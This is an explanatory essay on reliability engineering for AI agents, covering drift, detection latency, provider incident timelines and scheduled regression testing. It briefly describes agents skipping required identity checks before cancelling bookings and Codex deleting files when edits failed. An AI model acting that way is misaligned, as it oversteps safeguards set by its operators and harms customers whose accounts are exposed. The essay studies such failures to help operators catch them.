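# Reliability Engineering for AI Agents: Scheduled Tests, Detection Time and the Cost of Failures Found by Users

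## Reliability practice in software operations, and what changes with agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools. It might look up an order in a database, issue a refund and then write to the customer. Many companies that use agents rely on a provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to run the model. They send requests to an endpoint, the network address at which the provider serves a given model. A harness is the software around the model that holds its standing instructions (the system prompt), default settings, memory and connections to tools.

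An agent can get worse from one month to the next even if nobody at the company has changed it. Drift is a lasting change in behaviour that the operator did not intend, whatever the cause. It is hard to notice because a worse agent usually still answers politely and on time. Its mistakes are often silent failures, which are wrong results or skipped steps that produce no error message. The goal of reliability engineering for agents is to find and repair such failures before customers encounter them, and most of its methods come from the people who keep websites running.

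### How engineers keep a web service reliable

Those methods are called site reliability engineering, or SRE. Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded the practice, writes in Google's *Introduction* to the subject that he joined the company in 2003 to run a "production team" of seven engineers. Companies at the time usually split the work between developers, who wanted to release new features, and administrators, who wanted nothing to break. Most outages follow a change, so the two groups were constantly in conflict. Treynor Sloss staffed operations with people who could write software, limited their routine operational work to half their time, and gave developers and operations staff a shared number to manage.

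Suppose an online shop has an order-tracking page. A customer types in an order number, a server looks up the parcel, and the page shows where it is. The page handles a million requests a month.

The shop first needs a service level indicator, which Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines as a precise measurement of one aspect of the service. This could be the share of requests that get a valid answer. A service level objective is a target for that indicator, say 99.9% over 30 days. (A service level agreement is a contract that attaches consequences, such as a rebate, to missing the target.) The error budget is 100% minus the target, which here allows 0.1% of requests to fail, or 1,000 a month. Developers may use that budget for risky releases, and when it runs out, releases stop for a while. Google's engineers regard 100% as the wrong target for almost everything, because the customer's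 own laptop and home network fail far more than 0.001% of the time.

The shop tests the page with a synthetic probe, a small program that requests the status of a dummy order every minute and checks the reply. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* calls this black-box monitoring, which means testing behaviour that a user could see from outside. A 99.9% uptime target allows about nine hours of downtime a year, and Google considers more than one or two probes a minute excessive for a service with that target. Engineers also watch four "golden signals" from the servers: latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how close the system is to full capacity).

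When a signal goes wrong, software sends an alert, a notification meant for a human to read. Alerts that need immediate action are called pages, and those that can wait some days are called tickets. Many teams use burn-rate alerting, which triggers a page when failures consume the error budget too quickly. False alarms, raised when behaviour has not changed, take time to dismiss and can distract engineers from real problems. Engineers on Bigtable, a Google storage service, once received so many alerts that they often missed the problems that affected users. They temporarily loosened their target and turned off email alerts.

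Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, so careful teams release in stages. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a canary release, in which a small part of the service gets the new version for a limited time while engineers compare it with the rest. If the new version fails on 20% of requests and only 5% of traffic reaches it, the overall error rate is 1%. On the tracking page, a day of that fault would cause about 330 failed requests, a third of the monthly budget, compared with about 6,700 in a full release.

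Two averages summarise how well a team handles the faults it fails to prevent. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* defines mean time to detect as the average time from the start of an incident's impact until an operator can see the incident. Mean time to repair measures how long recovery takes, and Google's engineers found that written instructions prepared in advance cut it to about a third. Both averages need careful interpretation. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulations to show that statistics such as mean time to recovery are a poor basis for decisions or for judging trends. If a team has a dozen incidents a year, some lasting minutes and others days, its mean will vary widely by chance alone.

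### A cancellation with a missing step

The next example replaces the tracking page with an airline's support agent. Company policy requires the agent to verify who is writing before it accesses an account. A customer asks to cancel a flight and volunteers the booking reference.

1. The harness sends the message and the system prompt to the endpoint, and the model responds with a call to the booking-lookup tool.
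2. The tool returns the booking. At this point the agent should put a security question to the customer. It goes straight on, as if the reference had settled the matter.
3. The agent calls the cancellation tool with a valid booking number. The tool cancels the flight and records the refund.
4. The agent writes a friendly confirmation.

Each tool call returned a success code, so the error count stays at zero, and traffic and saturation are normal. Latency may improve slightly because the conversation is one exchange shorter. A probe that checks for a well-formed reply within five seconds passes, and the customer is satisfied. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same failure with a booking change. There, the caller was the account holder and nobody was harmed, but a stranger who guessed a booking reference could have changed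 the booking in the same way.

Web services can also fail while reporting success. Google counts a success code with the wrong content as an error, and its engineers warn that only end-to-end tests can detect this. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, by Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026), has a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails, which opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. But SRE developed mainly around availability and speed. Google advises every team to track correctness but adds that ensuring it is usually not an SRE responsibility, because correctness tends to depend on the data rather than the infrastructure.

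That division of labour does not work for agents. A support agent that is always available but sometimes cancels flights for strangers is unreliable. An ordinary end-to-end test is not enough to catch this. If the test compares only the final state of the database with the expected one, the cancellation above passes, because the customer wanted the flight cancelled and it was. The test must also examine the steps. This is easy for the verification rule, since a few lines of code can search the log for a verification before each cancellation. The airline can then set an objective, perhaps that 99.9% of cancellations follow a completed check. But somebody has to think of each rule beforehand, and many rules, such as "do not give in to an emotional appeal", cannot be checked so easily from a log.

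### Where drift comes from

Suppose the agent asked its security question dependably for months and now often leaves it out. The change could have come from any of these places:

- **Model weights:** the provider puts a retrained or different model behind the same endpoint.
- **Inference software and hardware:** the provider alters the code, number formats or chips that run the same weights.
- **Request routing:** the provider sends some requests to other servers with another configuration.
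- **Harness:** someone edits the system prompt, a default setting, the memory handling or a tool connection.
- **Tool schemas and data:** a tool starts to return its fields under new names, or a policy document changes.
- **Mix of users:** customers arrive with different requests, or put the same ones differently.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends that operators document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, since evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold. An airline can do this for its own harness and tools, but it can do so for the prompt, policy and model only if the provider tells it that something has changed. It also cannot run a canary on those changes, because it does not control which of its requests go to the new version. It can only compare results from before and after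 the change, which Google's release engineers call risky because anything else that happened in the meantime can also affect the results.

An agent can also fail more often because its mix of users changes. It may respond to any given message exactly as it did before, but more of the messages are now of the kind it handles badly. A fixed set of test tasks cannot reveal this, because the tasks don't change as the users do.

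Two other things can look like drift, and the first is random variation. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the temperature (the setting that controls deliberate randomness in a model's output) at zero wherever the model allowed it, and outcomes still differed between runs. They attribute this to causes on the server, namely rounding that depends on the order of additions, or the number of other requests the hardware is processing at that moment. An unchanged agent that succeeds 90% of the time on each of 50 test tasks will pass 45 of them on average, but passing 42 on Monday and 48 on Tuesday would not be unusual. Drift is a change in the underlying success rate, which a single low score seldom establishes.

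The other is a rise in what users expect. People build on the service they actually get rather than the published target. Google's engineers introduced planned outages of an internal service called Chubby because it had been more available than intended and others had come to depend on that. Customers who have watched an agent handle simple cancellations for half a year will start to bring it group bookings and disputed refunds. Complaints then rise even though the agent hasn't changed. Repeating old test tasks helps to tell these cases apart. If scores stay within their usual range while complaints rise, the first thing to check is whether users' expectations have changed, although the tests may also miss what people are complaining about.

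### Reliability measured against capability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied whether better models eliminate these problems. Their study first appeared in February 2026, and its later conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on 165 general assistant tasks, such as web research, from the GAIA benchmark, and on simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They used only 26 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times unchanged. They also reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that tools returned.

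They divide reliability into four dimensions, which they take from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people.

*Consistency* is whether the agent does the same thing each time it gets the same task. The score for outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance on every task has the same accuracy but scores (0.2)², or 0.04. (With only five runs per task, chance would lift the measured figure to about 0.23.) This difference matters a great deal for monitoring, because when the first agent fails a task it used to pass, something has changed, whereas the same failure by the second agent may just be chance. Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger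 ones on it. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

*Robustness* is whether performance holds up when conditions change. Most models still performed well when tools failed or data fields were reordered, but many did worse when the instruction was reworded, which should make no difference.

*Predictability* is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts whether it will succeed. Recent models have become better calibrated, so when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA, their ability to identify which tasks they will fail has stagnated or got worse.

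*Safety* here covers only how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. A second language model checked the transcripts for violations, including skipped identity checks. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall score but exclude safety, arguing that an average would hide a rare catastrophe. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

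Some of the flatness comes from how the score is built, since two of the three robustness measures are already near their maximum for most models. Twenty-six tasks is also a small sample of customer service, and each benchmark used a single harness, so another harness could produce a different profile. The low consistency is harder to attribute to the test design, because running the models at zero temperature should, if anything, have raised it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measurement because, although a perfect model would also be perfectly reliable, two agents with equal accuracy below 100% can differ greatly in how safe they are to deploy. That seems right, and it means that an operator who moves to a more accurate model has no assurance that its results will vary less from day to day.

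The study compares models with one another but does not follow a single deployed agent over time. Rabanser and colleagues recommend testing a deployed agent at regular intervals to catch unnoticed decline.

### Which classical methods carry over

Textbooks in reliability engineering, a field much older than the web, define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job for a given length of time, under stated conditions, without failing. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition cannot yet apply directly to agents because it is unclear what counts as a failure when an agent reaches a correct result unsafely, nobody can list in advance the situations an agent will meet, and the conditions keep changing. Pan and colleagues, three reliability engineers writing in September 2026, are more hopeful. They argue that the old methods work if several terms are redefined and the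 operator first writes down the failure definition, the operating conditions and the evidence.

| Classical method | Use with agents | What needs redefining |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability over a period | A claim about a stated function under stated conditions | The function now includes tool calls, retrieval and reasoning |
| Failure analysis and incident records | Catalogue of failure modes, causes and fixes | Failures also arise in memory, conduct and hand-offs |
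| Accelerated testing | Provoking rare failures on purpose | Stress means reworded requests, tool faults and misleading content |
| Statistical change detection | Sequential tests on a stream of scores | Successive results depend on one another, which upsets the usual assumptions |
| Models of repeated failures | Failure rates and their trends | Exposure may be task-hours or tool calls, and failures can cluster |
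| Reliability growth | Checking whether fixes lower the failure rate | A repair may be retraining, a new policy or a tighter permission |

Exposure, the amount of use over which failures accumulate, is the entry operators are most likely to get wrong. Pan and colleagues illustrate it with self-driving cars tested on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate per thousand miles was seven times Waymo's. The airline could misread its own counts in the same way. If skipped identity checks rise from 40 in May to 60 in June while cancellations double from 20,000 to 40,000, the agent has improved, because the share of cancellations with a skipped check has fallen from 0.2% to 0.15%.

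For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls as the equivalent of miles. The choice affects the measured failure rate. A new model version that needs fewer tool calls per cancellation will have more failures per call even if it fails on the same number of cancellations. For a support agent, the safest denominator is probably the number of requests that required the check.

Clustered failures also make it harder to tell whether reliability is improving. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, which looked like weak evidence of progress under a standard calculation. Once Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra scatter in the monthly counts, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero. Agent failures could easily cluster too, since one bad tool update can spoil a whole afternoon of conversations.

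Their worked cases cover cars, an image classifier and a driving simulator, but no language-model agent, and they acknowledge that no public collection of field records yet links agent failures to exposure and software version. The mapping is therefore a sound plan with little agent data behind it. It probably suits a narrow agent with a few tools and a known list of tasks better than a general assistant working on the open web, where the doubts of Rabanser and colleagues apply more strongly.

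### Measuring the delay

Time to detect also applies to agents, with some adjustment. *Detection latency* is the time from the start of a decline to when the operator recognises it. With the tracking page, the operator recognises a fault almost as soon as they see it. An agent's score, however, can stay two points lower on a dashboard for a week before someone accepts that the drop is a decline and not noise. The start of the decline is also uncertain, and often the operator can only reconstruct it afterwards from logs.

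The *detection window* is the longest detection latency that a monitoring arrangement is meant to allow. If the tracking page's probe runs every minute and pages an engineer after three failures in a row, the window is three or four minutes. If the airline tests its agent at six each morning and someone reads the results at nine, a decline that begins just after six on Monday can't show up in a test until Tuesday, and the operator learns of it about 27 hours after it began. If random variation hides the decline until the third test, the delay is 75 hours. The window applies only to behaviour that the tests exercise.

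The *undetected-failure rate* is the share of all failures that no test, monitor, reviewer or user report brings to the operator's notice. If the agent skips the identity check in 400 cancellations and the airline finds out about 300 of them, the rate is 25%, but the airline has no direct way to count the 400. Undetected failures also distort the mean time to detect, which includes only the failures that somebody found. A team that catches obvious failures within minutes but never catches subtle ones will report an excellent average. The skipped check is especially hard to detect because the one person who could have noticed it got the cancellation they asked for.

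## How user complaints reveal a decline, and how late

A company that never tests its agent will still learn of a decline eventually from customer complaints. Complaints are a kind of detector, like the probe on the tracking page, and their sensitivity and speed depend on several steps. The fault has to affect some of the traffic, some of the people affected have to notice, and some of those have to write in. Then somebody at the company has to tell their messages apart from the complaints that arrive every day anyway.

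AI services rely more than other software on people to report failures. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People (engineers or customers) reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services, and automated monitors found the rest. Some of this gap exists because the AI services were immature. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. But in 14.5% of the serious AI incidents, the service returned a bad answer without any error, and users often reported these incidents.

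Three provider investigations from 2025 and 2026 contain enough dates to show how long this takes.

### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to report odd or poor answers. The company eventually found three separate faults in the systems that serve the models.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some ordinary requests went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of its Sonnet 4 model, which could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. An unofficial summary of the company's postmortem, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), puts the initial share at about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The software news site InfoQ reports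 in *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) that misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September.

These shares understate how many people the fault affected. According to the same summary, about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too, so the fault could spoil a whole conversation. It was much rarer among customers who reached the model through other companies' clouds. It affected 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud at the peak, and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A company that used Claude through Google could therefore have read alarming posts for weeks about a fault that almost certainly did not affect it.

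The second fault began on 25 August, when a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips made the models occasionally pick tokens that didn't belong in the text. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

The third fault was more obscure. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software then chooses among the most likely ones. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find those, and in certain configurations it dropped the most likely token. A workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a related problem had been hiding this fault, and they removed it on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The resulting errors depended on unrelated details, such as whether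 debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, dates the fault from 26 August to 5 September for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. On 12 September, a week after engineers had fixed it in those models, the company added that it had also affected the older Opus 3.

Anthropic tested its models regularly during these weeks. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it still passes the task. The small share of traffic affected must also have made the problem harder to detect. If 0.8% of a test's 500 requests are misrouted, that is only four requests, and the model may well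 answer most of them correctly. A test that bypasses the live routing cannot reveal a routing error.

The complaints were also hard to interpret. The three faults caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the reports looked contradictory. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, wrote that the company had already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August, which gave users other reasons to complain. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic opened a public incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the routing error began and days after it grew.

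### OpenAI's search for a single cause

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, attracted similar complaints around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025. The Codex team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), says that neither the team's own use of Codex nor the product's main metrics showed anything wrong. The team investigated anyway in late October. They made it easier to send feedback from inside the program, linked each report to the hardware that had handled the request, and were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. A group of engineers spent a working week proposing explanations and testing them one at a time.

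The team found several small problems and no large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results. When an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and tried to recreate it, which is dangerous if interrupted halfway. A bug in the software that constrains the model's output made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team's write-up gives a share of traffic only for this bug. It gives no start dates for any of the problems, so their detection latencies are unknown.

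Compaction also contributed to the decline. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once, Codex has the model summarize it and continue from the summary. Tests confirmed that results get worse with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions were using it. People were also connecting more outside tools. So part of the decline came from changes in how people used Codex, and a fixed set of short test tasks would have missed that part.

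The investigation also missed a fault introduced in version 0.43 of the program, released on 1 October 2025. An outside developer, johnzfitch, traced it in January 2026 in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. Programs on a developer's computer use settings called environment variables to find shared libraries, including the fast ones for mathematics and graphics chips. As a security precaution, the new version deleted some of these settings when it started, and every program that Codex launched then ran without them. These programs usually fell back on a slower library instead of crashing, and in johnzfitch's benchmark a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71. johnzfitch filed the report, numbered 8945, on 8 January, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release. OpenAI's release notes confirm slowdowns of more than tenfold. According to the note attached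 to the fix, the precaution had not been a response to any known security problem.

This fault was probably not the large cause the team had been looking for. It affected only certain setups, slowed work more than it worsened answers, and shipped after the complaints had started. But it may explain why users in October kept saying that tasks took much longer than they should, while OpenAI's own latency figures had improved. Those figures would not have shown a slowdown in programs running on the user's computer. The team tested every version from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty one, but presumably on machines that did not need the missing settings.

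### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, Anthropic received another round of complaints, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the harness. The model's API was unaffected.

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. Claude Code has a setting for how long the model reasons before it acts, and some users had found the default so slow that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium and explained why in a message inside the product. Its tests had shown that medium gave slightly lower intelligence and much less waiting on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the old default.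 Anthropic knew about the trade-off from the start, so the 34 days measure how long it took to reverse its decision, not how long it took to detect a problem. However, a business that ran Claude Code from scripts could easily have mistaken the change for drift, because no one would have seen the message during an overnight job.

The second was a bug. From 26 March, Claude Code was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, so that resuming would cost less. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which left the model with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and strange tool choices. Others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because the deletions also prevented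 the system from reusing text it had already processed.

This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test and the staff's daily use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

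The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. The investigation was already under way, and engineers were removing lines from the prompt and running a wider set of tests to see what each line did. One of those tests showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

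Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first found them "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". Outsiders were collecting their own evidence, including an audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). It found that Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it towards editing straight away. By the time Anthropic published its explanation, several heavy users had told Fortune (2026) or posted publicly that they had cancelled their subscriptions.

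| Change | Start | Fix or reversal | Days | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude routing error | 5 Aug 2025 | 4 Sept 2025 | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% |
| Claude stray characters | 25 Aug 2025 | 2 Sept 2025 | 8 | Some requests to Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Claude token selection | 26 Aug 2025 | 5 Sept 2025 (Opus 3: 12 Sept) | 10 (17) | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
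| Codex language switching | Unpublished | Early Nov 2025 | Unknown | Under 0.25% of sessions |
| Codex missing settings | 1 Oct 2025 | 9 Jan 2026 | 100 | Setups that relied on the deleted settings |
| Claude Code lower effort (announced) | 4 Mar 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | 34 | Everyone who kept the default |
| Claude Code lost reasoning | 26 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 15 | Sessions resumed after an hour |
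| Claude Code word limits | 16 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 4 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

The time to a fix is longer than the detection latency because it also includes diagnosis and repair. Even so, the fault that lasted longest was one that only a minority of setups could experience, and the routing error lasted for weeks at 0.8% but only six days once it had spread.

### How many complaints a fault produces

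The number of extra complaints a fault causes each day is

complaints = traffic × share affected × share who notice × share who report

Suppose an online retailer's agent handles 10,000 requests a day, each from a different customer, and the retailer receives 40 complaints about the agent on a normal day. Assume that 2% of the customers who encounter a fault report it. This figure combines the last two terms of the formula, and would be right if, for example, 7% noticed the fault and 29% of those reported it.

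A fault in 0.8% of requests affects 80 customers and adds 1.6 complaints a day. If complaints arrive independently, a daily count that averages 40 has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3, so 1.6 more is too few to notice on any single day. Over *n* days the extra complaints add up to 1.6*n*, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to √(40*n*). A common threshold for treating a rise as real is three standard deviations, which the extra complaints reach when 1.6*n* = 3√(40*n*). This gives *n* = 9 × 40 / 1.6², or about 140 days. By then the actual count has only a 50% chance of having passed the threshold, and that assumes the retailer started counting on the day the fault began.

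A fault in 16% of requests adds 32 complaints a day. Three standard deviations of the daily complaint count is 19, so this fault stands out the same day.

| Share of requests affected | Extra complaints a day | Days to reach three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.6 | 141 |
| 2% | 4 | 23 |
| 5% | 10 | 4 |
| 9.5% | 19 | 1 |
| 16% | 32 | Less than 1 |

The wait is inversely proportional to the square of the share, so a fault half as common takes four times as long to show. If the retailer had suffered Anthropic's routing error, the first 24 days would have produced about 38 complaints beyond the expected 960, well within the normal range. The rise would have been obvious soon after 29 August.

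A larger operator can detect a fault from complaint counts much sooner. With 100 times the traffic and 100 times the complaints, the 0.8% fault would stand out in a day and a half. With 500 requests and two complaints a day, it would take more than seven years, so a small operator can't realistically find such a fault by counting complaints.

But Anthropic has millions of users, and by this calculation it should have spotted the routing error in early August. It didn't, which suggests that chance variation wasn't its main difficulty. The calculation assumes that the background rate of complaints stays constant and that someone is counting the right messages. That summer, other outages were adding complaints and nobody had an established way to link reports to recent changes, so neither assumption held. The estimate of 140 days is therefore optimistic for a company of the retailer's size.

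Sometimes no users notice a failure, as with the airline's skipped identity check, and then extra traffic makes no difference. Failures are also difficult to notice when the agent's output goes to other software. A Claude Code user quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but goes unnoticed in automated pipelines "until 3 tasks downstream".

### How many dissatisfied users report

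*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) provides some evidence on the 2%. It studied a coding assistant that Google's own developers use, following a random sample of 372 users through about 36,000 turns of conversation over nine weeks. The developers could rate every answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and did so on about 200 turns, or 0.6%. That includes thumbs-up ratings, so the rate of complaint was lower still.

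They then had a language model classify the tone of what developers typed next. It labeled about 7% of all turns negative and about 1% positive. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 85% of the negative labels. Only 32 of the roughly 2,900 turns with a clear tone, or about 1%, also had a thumb rating, so even developers who typed their annoyance to the assistant very rarely gave a rating.

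An earlier chatbot received more feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that from August to November 2022, 31% of users rated at least one message and 2.2% of the bot's messages received a thumbs-down. Those users had agreed to share their conversations for research, and may have been more willing than most to give feedback.

Consumer surveys find much higher rates. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 20,000 people in 14 countries. After a bad experience with a company, 29% told the company directly, down 7.5 points from 2021, and 30% told nobody. Consumer Scotland, a public body, found that eight in ten consumers who had suffered harm from a purchase took some action.

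Much of this difference comes from what each source counts. The surveys cover people who already know that something went wrong, and who probably remember the serious cases best, while the button rates cover every answer. Most of those answers were fine, and the irritation caused by the rest is often minor and brief. A customer who loses $400 because of an agent's mistake will probably behave like the people in the Scottish figures, but one who gets a slightly worse product recommendation may not notice.

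For a subtle decline, a 2% reporting rate seems a reasonable guess and may well be too high. Detection time depends heavily on this rate. If only 1% of affected customers complain, with the background still at 40, detecting the 0.8% fault takes about 560 days instead of 140. At 10%, it takes less than six days. An operator can estimate its own rate by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations, count the failures that affected a customer, and check how many of those customers complained.

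### What complaints find that tests omit

Users can find failures that tests miss because they bring work, computers and long-idle sessions that nobody thought to test. As far as the investigation shows, no one at OpenAI had tested Codex on a machine with johnzfitch's arrangement of libraries. Both companies credit outsiders with the diagnosis. Anthropic says that the people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems", and OpenAI thanks johnzfitch by name in its release notes.

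Human reports can also be fairly accurate. At Microsoft, Chen, Yan and colleagues found that 6.6% of the AI incidents reported by people were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those raised by monitors. People's reports took longer to resolve, partly because they more often went to the wrong team first. These reports had already become formal incidents, and raw complaints are much messier. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one person says that the program keeps hanging and asks whether there is an outage, while another finds it almost unusable for the smallest tasks. An engineer would have to investigate those two problems separately.

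The content of complaints can reveal a fault sooner than their total number. Suppose the retailer sorts its complaints by symptom, and someone normally mentions foreign characters in an answer once every ten days. A fault that adds 1.6 such complaints a day will probably produce at least three within two days, which would happen by chance in only about one two-day period in 900. Among 40 general complaints a day, the same increase went unnoticed for 140 days. This may be how OpenAI could trace the language-switching bug although it affected fewer than one session in 400. Sorting doesn't offer the same advantage for complaints like "It feels less intelligent", because people write that every day.

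### Complaints when nothing has changed

Complaints can also rise when the model has not changed. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The votes were on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. In the 14 pairs that visitors had judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair.

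The same people became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain the rise. The rise also remained after the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. They had only labels for the prompts, not the text, so visitors may have been asking harder questions in ways the labels missed. Either way, an operator would see complaints rise even though the agent had not changed.

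Across all the fixed pairs, the "both are bad" share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, about a tenth of its 17.1% average. Votes on a website are different from complaints to a company, but if the retailer's 40 complaints a day also grew by a tenth each month, the increase would exceed the 1.6 complaints a day from the small fault in less than two weeks. The 140-day calculation would then be useless, because by day 140 the retailer would be receiving more than 55 complaints a day from an unchanged agent.

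New releases can change the background rate of complaints much faster. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compares Reddit posts from before and after OpenAI released GPT-5, and finds that the share describing a decline in performance rose by 9.3 percentage points. Some of those people may well have been right, since GPT-5 was a different model. New faults are also most likely at a release, so complaints become noisier just when operators most need to monitor them.

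Ratings within a product have the same weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that the positive share of thumb ratings on Claude fell from 75.7% in October 2024 to 73.4% in November. With 42,857 ratings in each month, the drop is far too large to be chance. The ratings alone cannot show whether the model had got worse, users had become more demanding, or different people had started rating.

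Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that in 2024, while voters rejected more and more pairs of answers outright, their preference between the two models in a pair showed no trend. An operator can use this by saving some of its agent's answers each month. It can later give the same requests to the current agent and ask reviewers to choose between the old and new answers without telling them which is which. If they choose the old ones clearly more often, the agent has probably got worse. If they have no preference while complaints keep rising, the more likely cause is higher expectations, or new kinds of request that the saved ones don't include.

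## A daily regression run, step by step

Customers complain only after they have met a fault. A scheduled regression run can find the fault earlier by repeating a fixed set of test tasks at set intervals and comparing the results with earlier ones. In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) describe software that does this daily for customer-service agents. Both work at Yellow.ai, whose platform businesses use to build such agents, and they ran PRISM on 35 of them for three weeks. The steps are easiest to follow with the airline's cancellation agent as an example.

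### From a business rule to a test

The airline starts with its requirements in plain language. The agent must verify the customer before it opens a booking, offer a voucher if the fare is non-refundable, and hand over to the billing team if the booking is already cancelled. PRISM gives this text to a language model, together with descriptions of the agent's tools, and the model writes test cases. Each case has three parts:

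- **A script:** the customer's messages in order, such as a request to cancel Friday's flight, then the booking reference, then the answer to a security question.
- **Pass criteria:** statements that a grader can check, for example that the agent calls the verification tool before the cancellation tool.
- **Mock responses:** canned replies that stand in for the real tools. Here the booking lookup returns a non-refundable fare.

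If the lookup returns "already cancelled" instead, the same script tests the hand-over to billing. A mock that always returns the same value tests only one branch of the agent's instructions, so Chaitanya and Gundakaram advise operators to list every value a tool can return. PRISM also writes cases for tool errors and for wording that the law or company policy requires. Operators then edit the suite. The 35 agents ended up with between 12 and 147 tests each, and 52 on average.

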